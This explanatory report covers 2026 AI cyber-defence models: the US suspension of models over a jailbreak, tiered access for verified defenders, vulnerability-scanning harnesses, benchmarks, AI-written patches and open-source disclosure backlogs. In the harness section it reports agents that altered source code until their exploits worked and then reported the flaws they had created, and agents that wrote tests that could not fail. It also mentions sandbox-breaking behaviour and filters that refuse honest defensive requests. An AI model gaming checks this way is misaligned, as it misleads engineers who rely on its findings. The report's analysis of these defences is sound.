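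Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. International Glasswing partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated further. According to Fortune (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

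By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers and defenders. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

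One lasting result may be an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

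If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. No such scale existed in June, and the government and the company had to argue about severity after the models were off.

In the same month as the directive, the administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at first, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

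### Trusted Access for Cyber, from February to August

OpenAI had started two months before Anthropic. On 5 February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber security. In this pilot, OpenAI checked users' identity and trustworthiness before letting them use the model for riskier security work. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

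In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version meant to refuse fewer of the tasks that attackers and defenders have in common. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cyber security. This was a week after Anthropic chose its partners. But OpenAI also limited the new model at first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. At the end of the month it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for "critical cyber defenders" only. AI Law Wiki (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for the same kind of restriction.

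OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI designed the preview mainly to refuse less often, but the full version, announced on 22 June in *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026), was also more capable. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, slightly above ordinary GPT-5.5's 81.8%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, it scored 39.5% against 25.95%. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, but either way it helps defenders who need to know whether a flaw is dangerous.

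By June OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 10 August it reorganised the two restricted levels under Daybreak, its wider programme of security tools and partnerships. The level for verified defenders became Daybreak Blue. Organisations that carry out authorised attacks could apply for Daybreak Red, which came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

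The two tiers differ widely in how much offensive work they allow. In tests described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. Standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, or 2% with Daybreak Blue switched on. Blue is for tasks such as analysing malicious software, where a standard model might refuse an honest request because the material looks dangerous.

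### What the public and verified defenders can use in December 2026

Anyone with an ordinary Claude account can use Fable 5.2, which came out in November. It helps people review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts, but it blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and regards the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If so, Anthropic has made the filter more precise since June while keeping it strong.

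OpenAI offers its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary GPT accounts with standard safeguards. Defenders can use them for threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), code review, patching and general defence.

Beyond that, people have to apply for access. The tiers below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's list for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
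|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business check; sign-in with a second factor |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of past testing work; background checks; company-controlled devices |
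| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | The same security controls and more; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Triage, malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
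| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits, use of the cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic introduced the current three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. The program previously had a single level and did not cover Mythos. All three tiers now include Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards are looser in some tiers than in others. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service, as well as any request whose stated purpose is malicious.

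A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a client reference, report or contract from the past twelve months. These conditions are demanding but specific, and a competent small firm could meet them. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access.

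Members also accept monitoring, and Anthropic normally requires them to let it store their data so that staff can review what its automated systems flag, though some organisations are exempt. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service cannot yet support that human review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. OpenAI does not promise approved users that it will keep none of their data. Daybreak stays off until an administrator or user switches it on.

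Both companies worry about stolen accounts. An intruder who takes over an account with Red Team Access could, under a respectable firm's name, have the model write exploits, which the public version blocks. This risk explains the hardware keys, the seat limits and Anthropic's rule that Defense Access members must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

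The two companies treat individuals differently. An independent researcher can get Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards through Defense Access. At OpenAI, the same researcher can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some other models but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said on 1 September that it would expand access to Astra's advanced cyber work through Blue, but it was still working on this in late November. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest cyber model.

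Access through a vendor's product matters most to organisations that would never apply for it themselves. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to use their access for customers, except through its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which includes CrowdStrike, Cisco, IBM and Accenture. Partners can use Blue or Red in their products and services, but their customers do not get the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity checks, agreed limits on what a partner may test, logging and human oversight as possible safeguards, depending on the work. In one use described in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Check Point applies the models to work out which flaws attackers could actually exploit and to build protections against them.

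Anthropic has a stricter version of the same rule. A security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers customers with verified access. The firm's staff can do the work and hand over reviewed results, or the firm can sell a defensive product in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. As an exception, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through its own code-scanning tool, Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. This is presumably because a tool that scans code and tracks repairs leaves less room for misuse.

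### Who should choose the defenders

In June Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cyber security, because a security company's success now depended partly on whether a developer had given it access. A vendor they turn away may lose business to a rival they accept. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the developers commercially, since it lets them sell a capability they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

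Users who lose access by mistake can find it hard to get it back. In August some OpenAI users lost their existing access. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on the company's user forum, that OpenAI had approved the account for Daybreak Blue more than a month earlier and had confirmed that a technical fault ended the access. When the user verified again, the result was "ineligible", and support staff said they could neither change it nor restore the earlier approval. Another user reported losing access on 19 August while working with the model. The same complaints appear in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026). These are the users' own accounts, and OpenAI may have had reasons that it did not share. Explaining every rejection would also help impostors pass next time, but a researcher whose work depends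 on the model needs at least a person who can correct a fault that the company admits.

Anthropic's rules are somewhat better here. The company tells applicants what evidence to provide and lets them apply again after seven days, but it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Axios reported in June that the price of heavy use and constantly changing rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. The experts it interviewed thought such companies could defend themselves without those models. That is probably right for the many small companies that write no software, since they mostly need basic security measures. It is less reassuring for small software makers, because an attacker may search their code for flaws with a better model than they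 can get.

Countries are in a similar position. By late June OpenAI had Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and it worked closely with the US and UK governments. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia was on the list. Anthropic's partners came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it wanted to reach much further. But the June directive showed foreign partners that a decision in Washington could end their access overnight. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first.

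One argument for tight control is that a developer cannot take back an exploit once a model has written it. Spies and criminals have good reasons to pose as security researchers, and some can afford to set up a convincing company to do so. Each approved account is one more that somebody could steal or misuse. Starting with a small group also lets developers learn how people abuse a new model before they admit a larger one. In June, Anthropic expected that other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards, so it wanted the most important software repaired first.

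Stamos and the other signatories thought that freely available models were already close enough to the restricted ones that limiting access would hurt defenders more than attackers. The disagreement is largely about how far the restricted models are ahead of those an attacker can download. If they are far ahead, it may be worth keeping a thousand honest firms waiting to keep out one capable criminal group, but if the gap is small, those firms wait while criminals use something nearly as good. The gap also depends on the task. There was evidently none for the flaws in the Amazon report, but Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits in the spring.

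That is a reason to loosen access for ordinary defensive work quickly and keep the strictest checks for exploit writing, which is roughly what both companies now do. It leaves open who should do the checking. A developer knows its model best but profits from the outcome, while a democratic government is accountable to voters, but only its own. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, together with the US government, so a foreign grid operator that wants this access for its own testers needs the approval of US officials.

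## Products that find flaws and write fixes

Defenders need more than access to a capable model. An ordinary AI agent pointed at a large codebase follows one idea at a time, reads a small part of the code, and loses track of earlier findings once it has taken in more text than it can handle. AI security products therefore run the model inside a harness, software that divides the job into steps, runs many copies of the model on narrow tasks, and stores what they find.

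The approach predates the current models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, but the finalists' systems also found some real ones. The finalists published their systems as open source. Those systems relied heavily on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program malformed input until it crashes. In today's products, the model does far more of the work, by reading the code and running experiments on it.

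### From source code to a tested fix

Suppose a company's website lets customers upload invoices. The code that reads each file takes the length of one field from the file and never checks it, so a false length could make the code read memory it should not.

A product would start with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and where they could get in. Here it should record that strangers control the uploaded files. Codex Security, OpenAI's product, writes this description in plain language and lets developers correct it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*. If the threat model leaves out the upload page, the agents may hardly look at the code behind it. If it treats trusted staff as attackers, they will report permitted actions, such as an authorised employee writing to the database, as flaws. Cloudflare's *Build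 your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company scans its own code. To prevent such reports, its agents must name the attacker and the boundary the attacker would cross before they can file a finding. Cloudflare's checkers also rejected fewer findings, down from 40% to 11%, partly because this first stage gave the agents better background.

Next, many agents search the code in parallel, each for one kind of attack. Most of their errors are missed flaws. Before Cloudflare built the harness, it ran a single set of instructions on one project at a time, and one run found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together. The flaws it found tended to be the simpler ones. Agents also miss some flaws because the model's provider occasionally returns an error message as ordinary text, which a poorly designed harness records as a finished search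 that found nothing. Cloudflare therefore repeats every search that finds nothing. Nobody can calculate how many flaws such a system misses, because no real codebase comes with a complete list of them.

An agent then checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The invoice flaw is harmless if an earlier part of the website rejects every file with a false length. To check this, the agent may have to follow the data through several projects and read the live system's settings. Cloudflare's agents look up these settings in its internal wiki, tickets and configuration files. An out-of-date wiki page can presumably mislead an agent as easily as an employee.

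If the flaw looks reachable, an agent builds the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and tries the attack. This step removes many false reports, but an agent can still pass it with a false finding. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code until their exploit worked, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that could not fail. Cloudflare now runs every exploit against an untouched copy of the code, and a separate agent tries to disprove each finding. Later, a different model judges the findings again, since two models are less likely to make the same mistake.

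OpenAI has published figures for this step from an emergency sprint in which more than 250 of its people searched and repaired its own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings and that the false-positive rate after this check was 0.81%, so engineers who receive only reproduced findings will waste very little time on false ones. Some of the findings that agents did not reproduce may still be real, because tests can fail when the sandbox lacks a service or has the wrong settings. OpenAI had to work through many such problems before it could tell whether a flaw had failed to reproduce or the test had not run properly. Codex Security logs the findings that fail in the sandbox so that developers can look at them again.

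The agents also report the same flaw repeatedly. OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates, and Cloudflare removed 5,442 of its 13,841 findings (39%) for the same reason. It is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same underlying mistake, so Cloudflare uses dedicated agents to decide.

The patch for the invoice flaw might be one line that rejects impossible lengths. To test it, an agent runs the attack before and after the change, and the attack has to work the first time and fail the second. This shows that the patch stops this attack, but a slightly different file might still get through, and the test shows little about the rest of the program. Cloudflare normally runs only the test for that flaw at this stage, and it warns that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while quietly breaking an unrelated feature.

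Finally, a person reviews the patch, and the work slows down. In Cloudflare's example of a project with about 30,000 lines of code, the system takes roughly 14 hours to scan the code and propose patches for about 80 flaws. Getting the ten or so most urgent fixes into live systems then takes five days, and the rest take another two or three weeks, because installing them all at once would break things. OpenAI also found that some patches its engineers had accepted had not reached all of its machines, so it began checking fixes again after deployment.

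### Codex Security, Claude Security and CodeMender

Codex Security began as Aardvark, a tool that OpenAI built for its own code. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* already described the sandbox test and a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI opened Codex Security to customers as a research preview in March 2026 and added a plugin for Codex, its coding tool. The plugin can also take in reports from other scanners or bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and write patches for a whole backlog. In July OpenAI published the code of a command-line version, but only approved customers could use the scanner behind it, according to *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

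Claude Security, Anthropic's counterpart, is still in public beta for companies on the Enterprise plan. It scans the whole codebase once and then rescans changes according to their risk and complexity. Techzine reported in the spring that each finding comes with an estimate of the model's confidence, a severity rating and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic says each finding first goes through "adversarial verification", which, unlike OpenAI's and Google's sandbox tests, need not involve running an attack. Claude Security's main advantage is probably that it can scan with the restricted Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, customers then write the fixes with whatever models their own accounts include, and the separate plugin for Anthropic's coding tool can scan with Mythos only if the account includes it.

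Google has two efforts with similar aims. Big Sleep is an in-house project that uses AI to find unknown flaws, and its team also tests Google's new cyber models. CodeMender is the product, which Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced as a research project in October 2025. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source software before Google began offering it to customers in July 2026. It was still a preview in November.

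CodeMender's agent runs on Google's computers, while a program on the customer's machine sends it excerpts of the code and carries out its commands. Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026) describes how the agent builds an exploit in a customer-controlled sandbox, then has another model check the patch for damage to the rest of the application. An agent that writes and runs exploits needs to stay inside its sandbox, and *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the controls Google added in November.

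Google also relies more on cheap models than its rivals do. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small general model, as the default. Google offers its specialised cyber models only to governments and selected partners at first. CodeMender can call one of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, up to five times and combine the answers into one report, which Google DeepMind (2026) found competitive with much larger models. Repeated calls make sense for scanning because a single run misses so much.

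None of the three products changes a customer's code without a person's approval. The companies' published figures cannot be used to rank the products, because each company counts something different.

### What developers share besides the products

A company that wants to build its own system can now start from other people's work. The simplest thing to share is a skill, a file of reusable instructions for a model. Cloudflare published the skill its harness grew out of, about 450 lines that take an agent through a security audit. Anthropic offers more, but only to qualifying customers who ask: the skills that it and its Glasswing partners wrote, a harness that maps a codebase and runs the scanning agents, and a tool that builds threat models. Anthropic also pointed defenders to the Foundry Security Spec, an open-source specification from its partner Cisco that helps others build an evaluation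 system like Cisco's own.

OpenAI went further in September by publishing the architecture of what it calls its Defense Factory, a process that runs from listing the company's systems to retesting each deployed fix. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* matches published skills to each stage and proposes a six-week plan, in which some teams fix the most urgent problems while others work out which team owns which system. Ownership matters because a confirmed flaw with no owner stays open, and OpenAI needed several rounds of work before teams accepted 90.6% of the flaws its agents assigned to them.

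OpenAI's playbook also promotes the company's products, since its next steps for readers include applying for OpenAI's cyber models and using its plugin. Cloudflare advises companies to build a harness that works with any model, because different models find different flaws and a model can become unavailable. It published that advice on 18 June, six days after the US directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

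These materials mostly help organisations that already have security engineers. Cloudflare took about six weeks to go from its first skill to a system covering 128 code repositories, and recommends that newcomers build only the searching and checking stages at first. A finished product suits a company with no engineers better. By September, OpenAI's partners had put its cyber models into more than 35 products and services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Attackers also gain something from the published instructions, but they can't use the stages that depend on inside knowledge, such as the live configuration and the list of owners.

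### Results on companies' own code

The most quoted results come from Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, though no published rate supports that judgement. The count shows that the model finds many problems in code that a competent security company was already looking after, but it doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have used.

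Cloudflare's own figures from June are more informative because they cover every stage. Its harness, which runs whichever model is best at the time, produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 survived the first validation. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Removing duplicates and setting aside 1,154 findings that concerned the wrong project or posed little risk left 7,245 for engineers to deal with. Roughly a third of the raw output was therefore worth an engineer's time, and anyone who reports raw findings should expect a similar reduction. Cloudflare added that the findings did not represent unpatched flaws in its live systems, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that security teams were still working through the reports and applying fixes.

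Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Fixes are stronger evidence than findings alone, because Mozilla's engineers judged each flaw worth a code change. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model surely explains part of the difference, but Mozilla may also have searched harder or used the model better. The number of fixes doesn't measure how many flaws remain, or how many of the 271 an attacker would have found.

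Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it entered public beta. They used Opus 4.7, which was available to anyone, so defenders can do useful work without a restricted model. Because the companies were repairing their own code, they did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers. Anthropic did not report the severity of the flaws, so it is unclear how many were serious.

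By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the system had automatically marked over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI displayed the larger figure prominently, but the smaller one is safer to quote. A person who marks a finding as fixed has at least looked at it, though some people will close a report just to clear their list. OpenAI did not explain how the automatic check works. If it relies on a later scan no longer reporting the flaw, it could count code that somebody deleted for other reasons, or flaws that remain but that the second scan missed. Missed flaws are a serious possibility because, in Cloudflare's experience, one run finds only half the bugs.

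### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model attempts the same tasks and the testers know the answers. In June, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5-Cyber's scores on three benchmarks. Newer models have already beaten all three scores, though only narrowly on CyberGym.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|
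| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in real software | 85.6% | 86.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, September |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits that run the attacker's code | 39.5% | 54.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon, October |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software over a long task and demonstrate them | 69.8% | 88.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon, October |

In September, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored just under 84% on CyberGym, SiliconANGLE reported, so close that the test is no longer much help in telling which model is better. The October scores come from Google DeepMind. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was giving the model to vetted defenders first. The best of the other models in Google's comparison reached 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, so the gap between models is now much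 wider in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

ExploitBench, an earlier test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in May, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. With occasional human hints, Mythos Preview reached the top stage, where it could run any command, on 21 of the flaws, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* also reports that the full set of Mythos runs cost about $36,400, twelve times as much as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's model might therefore have closed some of the gap with a similar budget.

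The flaws in ExploitBench were public, so a model may have read about them in training. ExploitBench partly addresses this by including some flaws with no public exploit or bug report, but searching live code addresses it better. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), Google used Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to search V8, and it found 55 confirmed issues, including ten that both the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 had missed. That is a good result for a small model, though Google chose the comparison and Opus 4.6 was several months old.

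All these tests end when the model has found or exploited the flaw, so they don't evaluate fixes. Evidence on patches has to come from the people who install them.

### Wrong patches and early releases

Agents wrote all the fixes in OpenAI's sprint, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of them. That rate is low, but engineers usually roll back a change because something visibly stops working. A patch that only partly fixes a flaw breaks nothing, so it may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. OpenAI also had advantages that most organisations lack, including a working copy of each service to test on and engineers who know the code.

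Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, thinks AI models are quite good at finding suspected security problems, but he estimates that a third or more of what they produce is wrong or would do damage. Linux Pro Magazine reported the remark in connection with his decision to reject nearly all AI-written patches in one part of the kernel, a rule he made mainly because new developers learn on that code. His estimate is worse than OpenAI's figure but doesn't contradict it, because it covers whatever people send him, from any model and with any amount of checking. The gap suggests that checking matters at least as much as the model.

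On 12 November, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, began offering customers of its Ubuntu Pro subscription patches from an AI system called Surge before the patches have passed Canonical's full tests. It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* reports that the company's teams shipped about 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 and about 3,100 by mid-2026. Canonical expects the number of reported flaws to grow roughly tenfold in 2027.

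Surge mostly backports fixes, adapting a fix for the current version of a program to the older version in a stable Ubuntu release. Agents first check whether Ubuntu contains the affected software and fetch the original fix. Several competing models each write an adapted patch, and a panel of other models must agree on one. If the panel cannot agree or its confidence is low, a Canonical engineer takes over. The chosen patch must then pass the same automatic tests as any other Ubuntu package. Canonical's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports* explains that the result goes into a separate Edge archive, which customers must switch on, while ordinary security updates still wait for human validation.

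Backporting is a sensible place to start because the agents can copy from a correct fix, which is easier than inventing one, and a panel of models can compare each candidate with the original. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all make the same mistake about the older code. Canonical keeps the kernel out of Surge, and kernel fixes go through a two-week cycle that ends with tests on thousands of physical machines.

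The argument for early release is that Surge works only on flaws that are already public (n-days), so attackers can study the original fix while Ubuntu's users wait for the adapted one. But a customer who switches Edge on also becomes responsible for deciding whether a patch is safe to run, as Help Net Security points out in *Ubuntu AI security patches are here* (2026). A bank with spare machines can test the patch on them for a day under its normal workload and still protect an exposed server much sooner than if it waited for the ordinary update. A small organisation with one server and nobody to test the patch would be relying on code that possibly no person has read, and would usually do better to take the server off the internet until the ordinary update arrives.

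## Open-source maintainers and the backlog of unfixed flaws

Canonical's agents can only adapt existing fixes, and maintainers usually write those fixes for open-source software. Most projects have very few maintainers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. These small teams now receive flaw reports from anyone with a capable model.

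Anthropic provides the best public record of what happens to such reports. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics on this subject, calls it the first organisation to do this work publicly enough for outsiders to examine.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

In the spring, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75.

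Of the 6,202, checkers had looked at 28%, Anthropic had disclosed 9% and maintainers had patched 1%. Much of the delay was on Anthropic's side, since it had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers had asked for everything at once, so Anthropic had disclosed about 175 of the 530 with only the model's estimate of how serious they were.

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share. Most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches with Claude's help and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

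By November the 90-day period explained much less of the backlog. The table compares the 2 November version of Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings (Anthropic, 2026) with the first version, published on 22 May (Anthropic, 2026). The table covers flaws of every severity, so it shows 97 patches for May instead of 75.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws ("candidates") | 23,019 | 37,966 |
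| Outside firms had checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms had confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic had reported after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Anthropic had reported without a check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's models produced 14,947 new candidates, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491, and maintainers patched another 532. That is about four new candidates for every report and 28 for every patch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its findings at its pace until then. That estimate now looks optimistic, even though, as he noted, many candidates might not survive triage.

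The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that first batch after more than five months. Some of the remainder were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals, and many were minor flaws that a busy maintainer could reasonably leave for later. The 90-day period cannot explain the rest, because it has already passed for the whole batch.

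The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, although some of the November reports had only just gone out. Anthropic has a backlog too. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed, it had passed on 1,862 through the checked route. The other 4,147 include repeats and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic admits that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

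### How 217 fixes and 629 fixes can both be right

On 9 November Garrity published VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 217 fixes, about a third of the dashboard's figure.

The difference arises because Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, while the dashboard covers every patch that Anthropic knows about, probably including patches for flaws that are still secret. In the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details have not changed. Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends.

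Two months earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had noticed the mismatch between 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected careless record-keeping. By November the ledger's figure had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. Garrity then wrote that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more", which is true of the ledger but would wrongly suggest to readers that repairs had almost stopped.

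Both counts can produce very different percentages, depending on what one divides by.

| Share of | Using the ledger's 217 | Using the dashboard's 629 |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| The 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| The 6,009 flaws that outside firms confirmed | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| The 5,276 ledger entries left after duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| The 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

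The row for confirmed flaws is only a rough guide, because some patches fixed flaws that no firm had checked. Many of the 7,349 ledger entries are still sealed hashes, although VulnCheck describes the entries as "made public".

The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) misstated two of these shares. Poireault wrote that "almost 13% (4866)" of the 5,276 remaining flaws had reached maintainers. The correct share is 92%, and 13% is the share of all 37,966 candidates. Poireault also put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings, when they are 0.57%.

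The 12% is the fairest figure for judging maintainers, because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 1.7% is a closer measure of how much of what the models found is now repaired, but it understates progress because it counts all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Some of those will turn out not to be flaws, and many more will be too minor to be worth a maintainer's time.

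### VulnCheck's and Schneier's objections

Garrity also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published this year, and found that attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. He thinks this falls well short of what Anthropic led people to expect in April, when it spoke of thousands of serious flaws.

The CVE count is a poor measure of how many flaws people have fixed. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and Anthropic's findings have led to 503 advisories on GitHub, compared with 230 CVE entries. The figure of 217 fixes also seems too low given Garrity's own count of 442, since software makers normally publish a CVE entry with the fix. But even a generous count of published results is far below the thousands that Anthropic announced.

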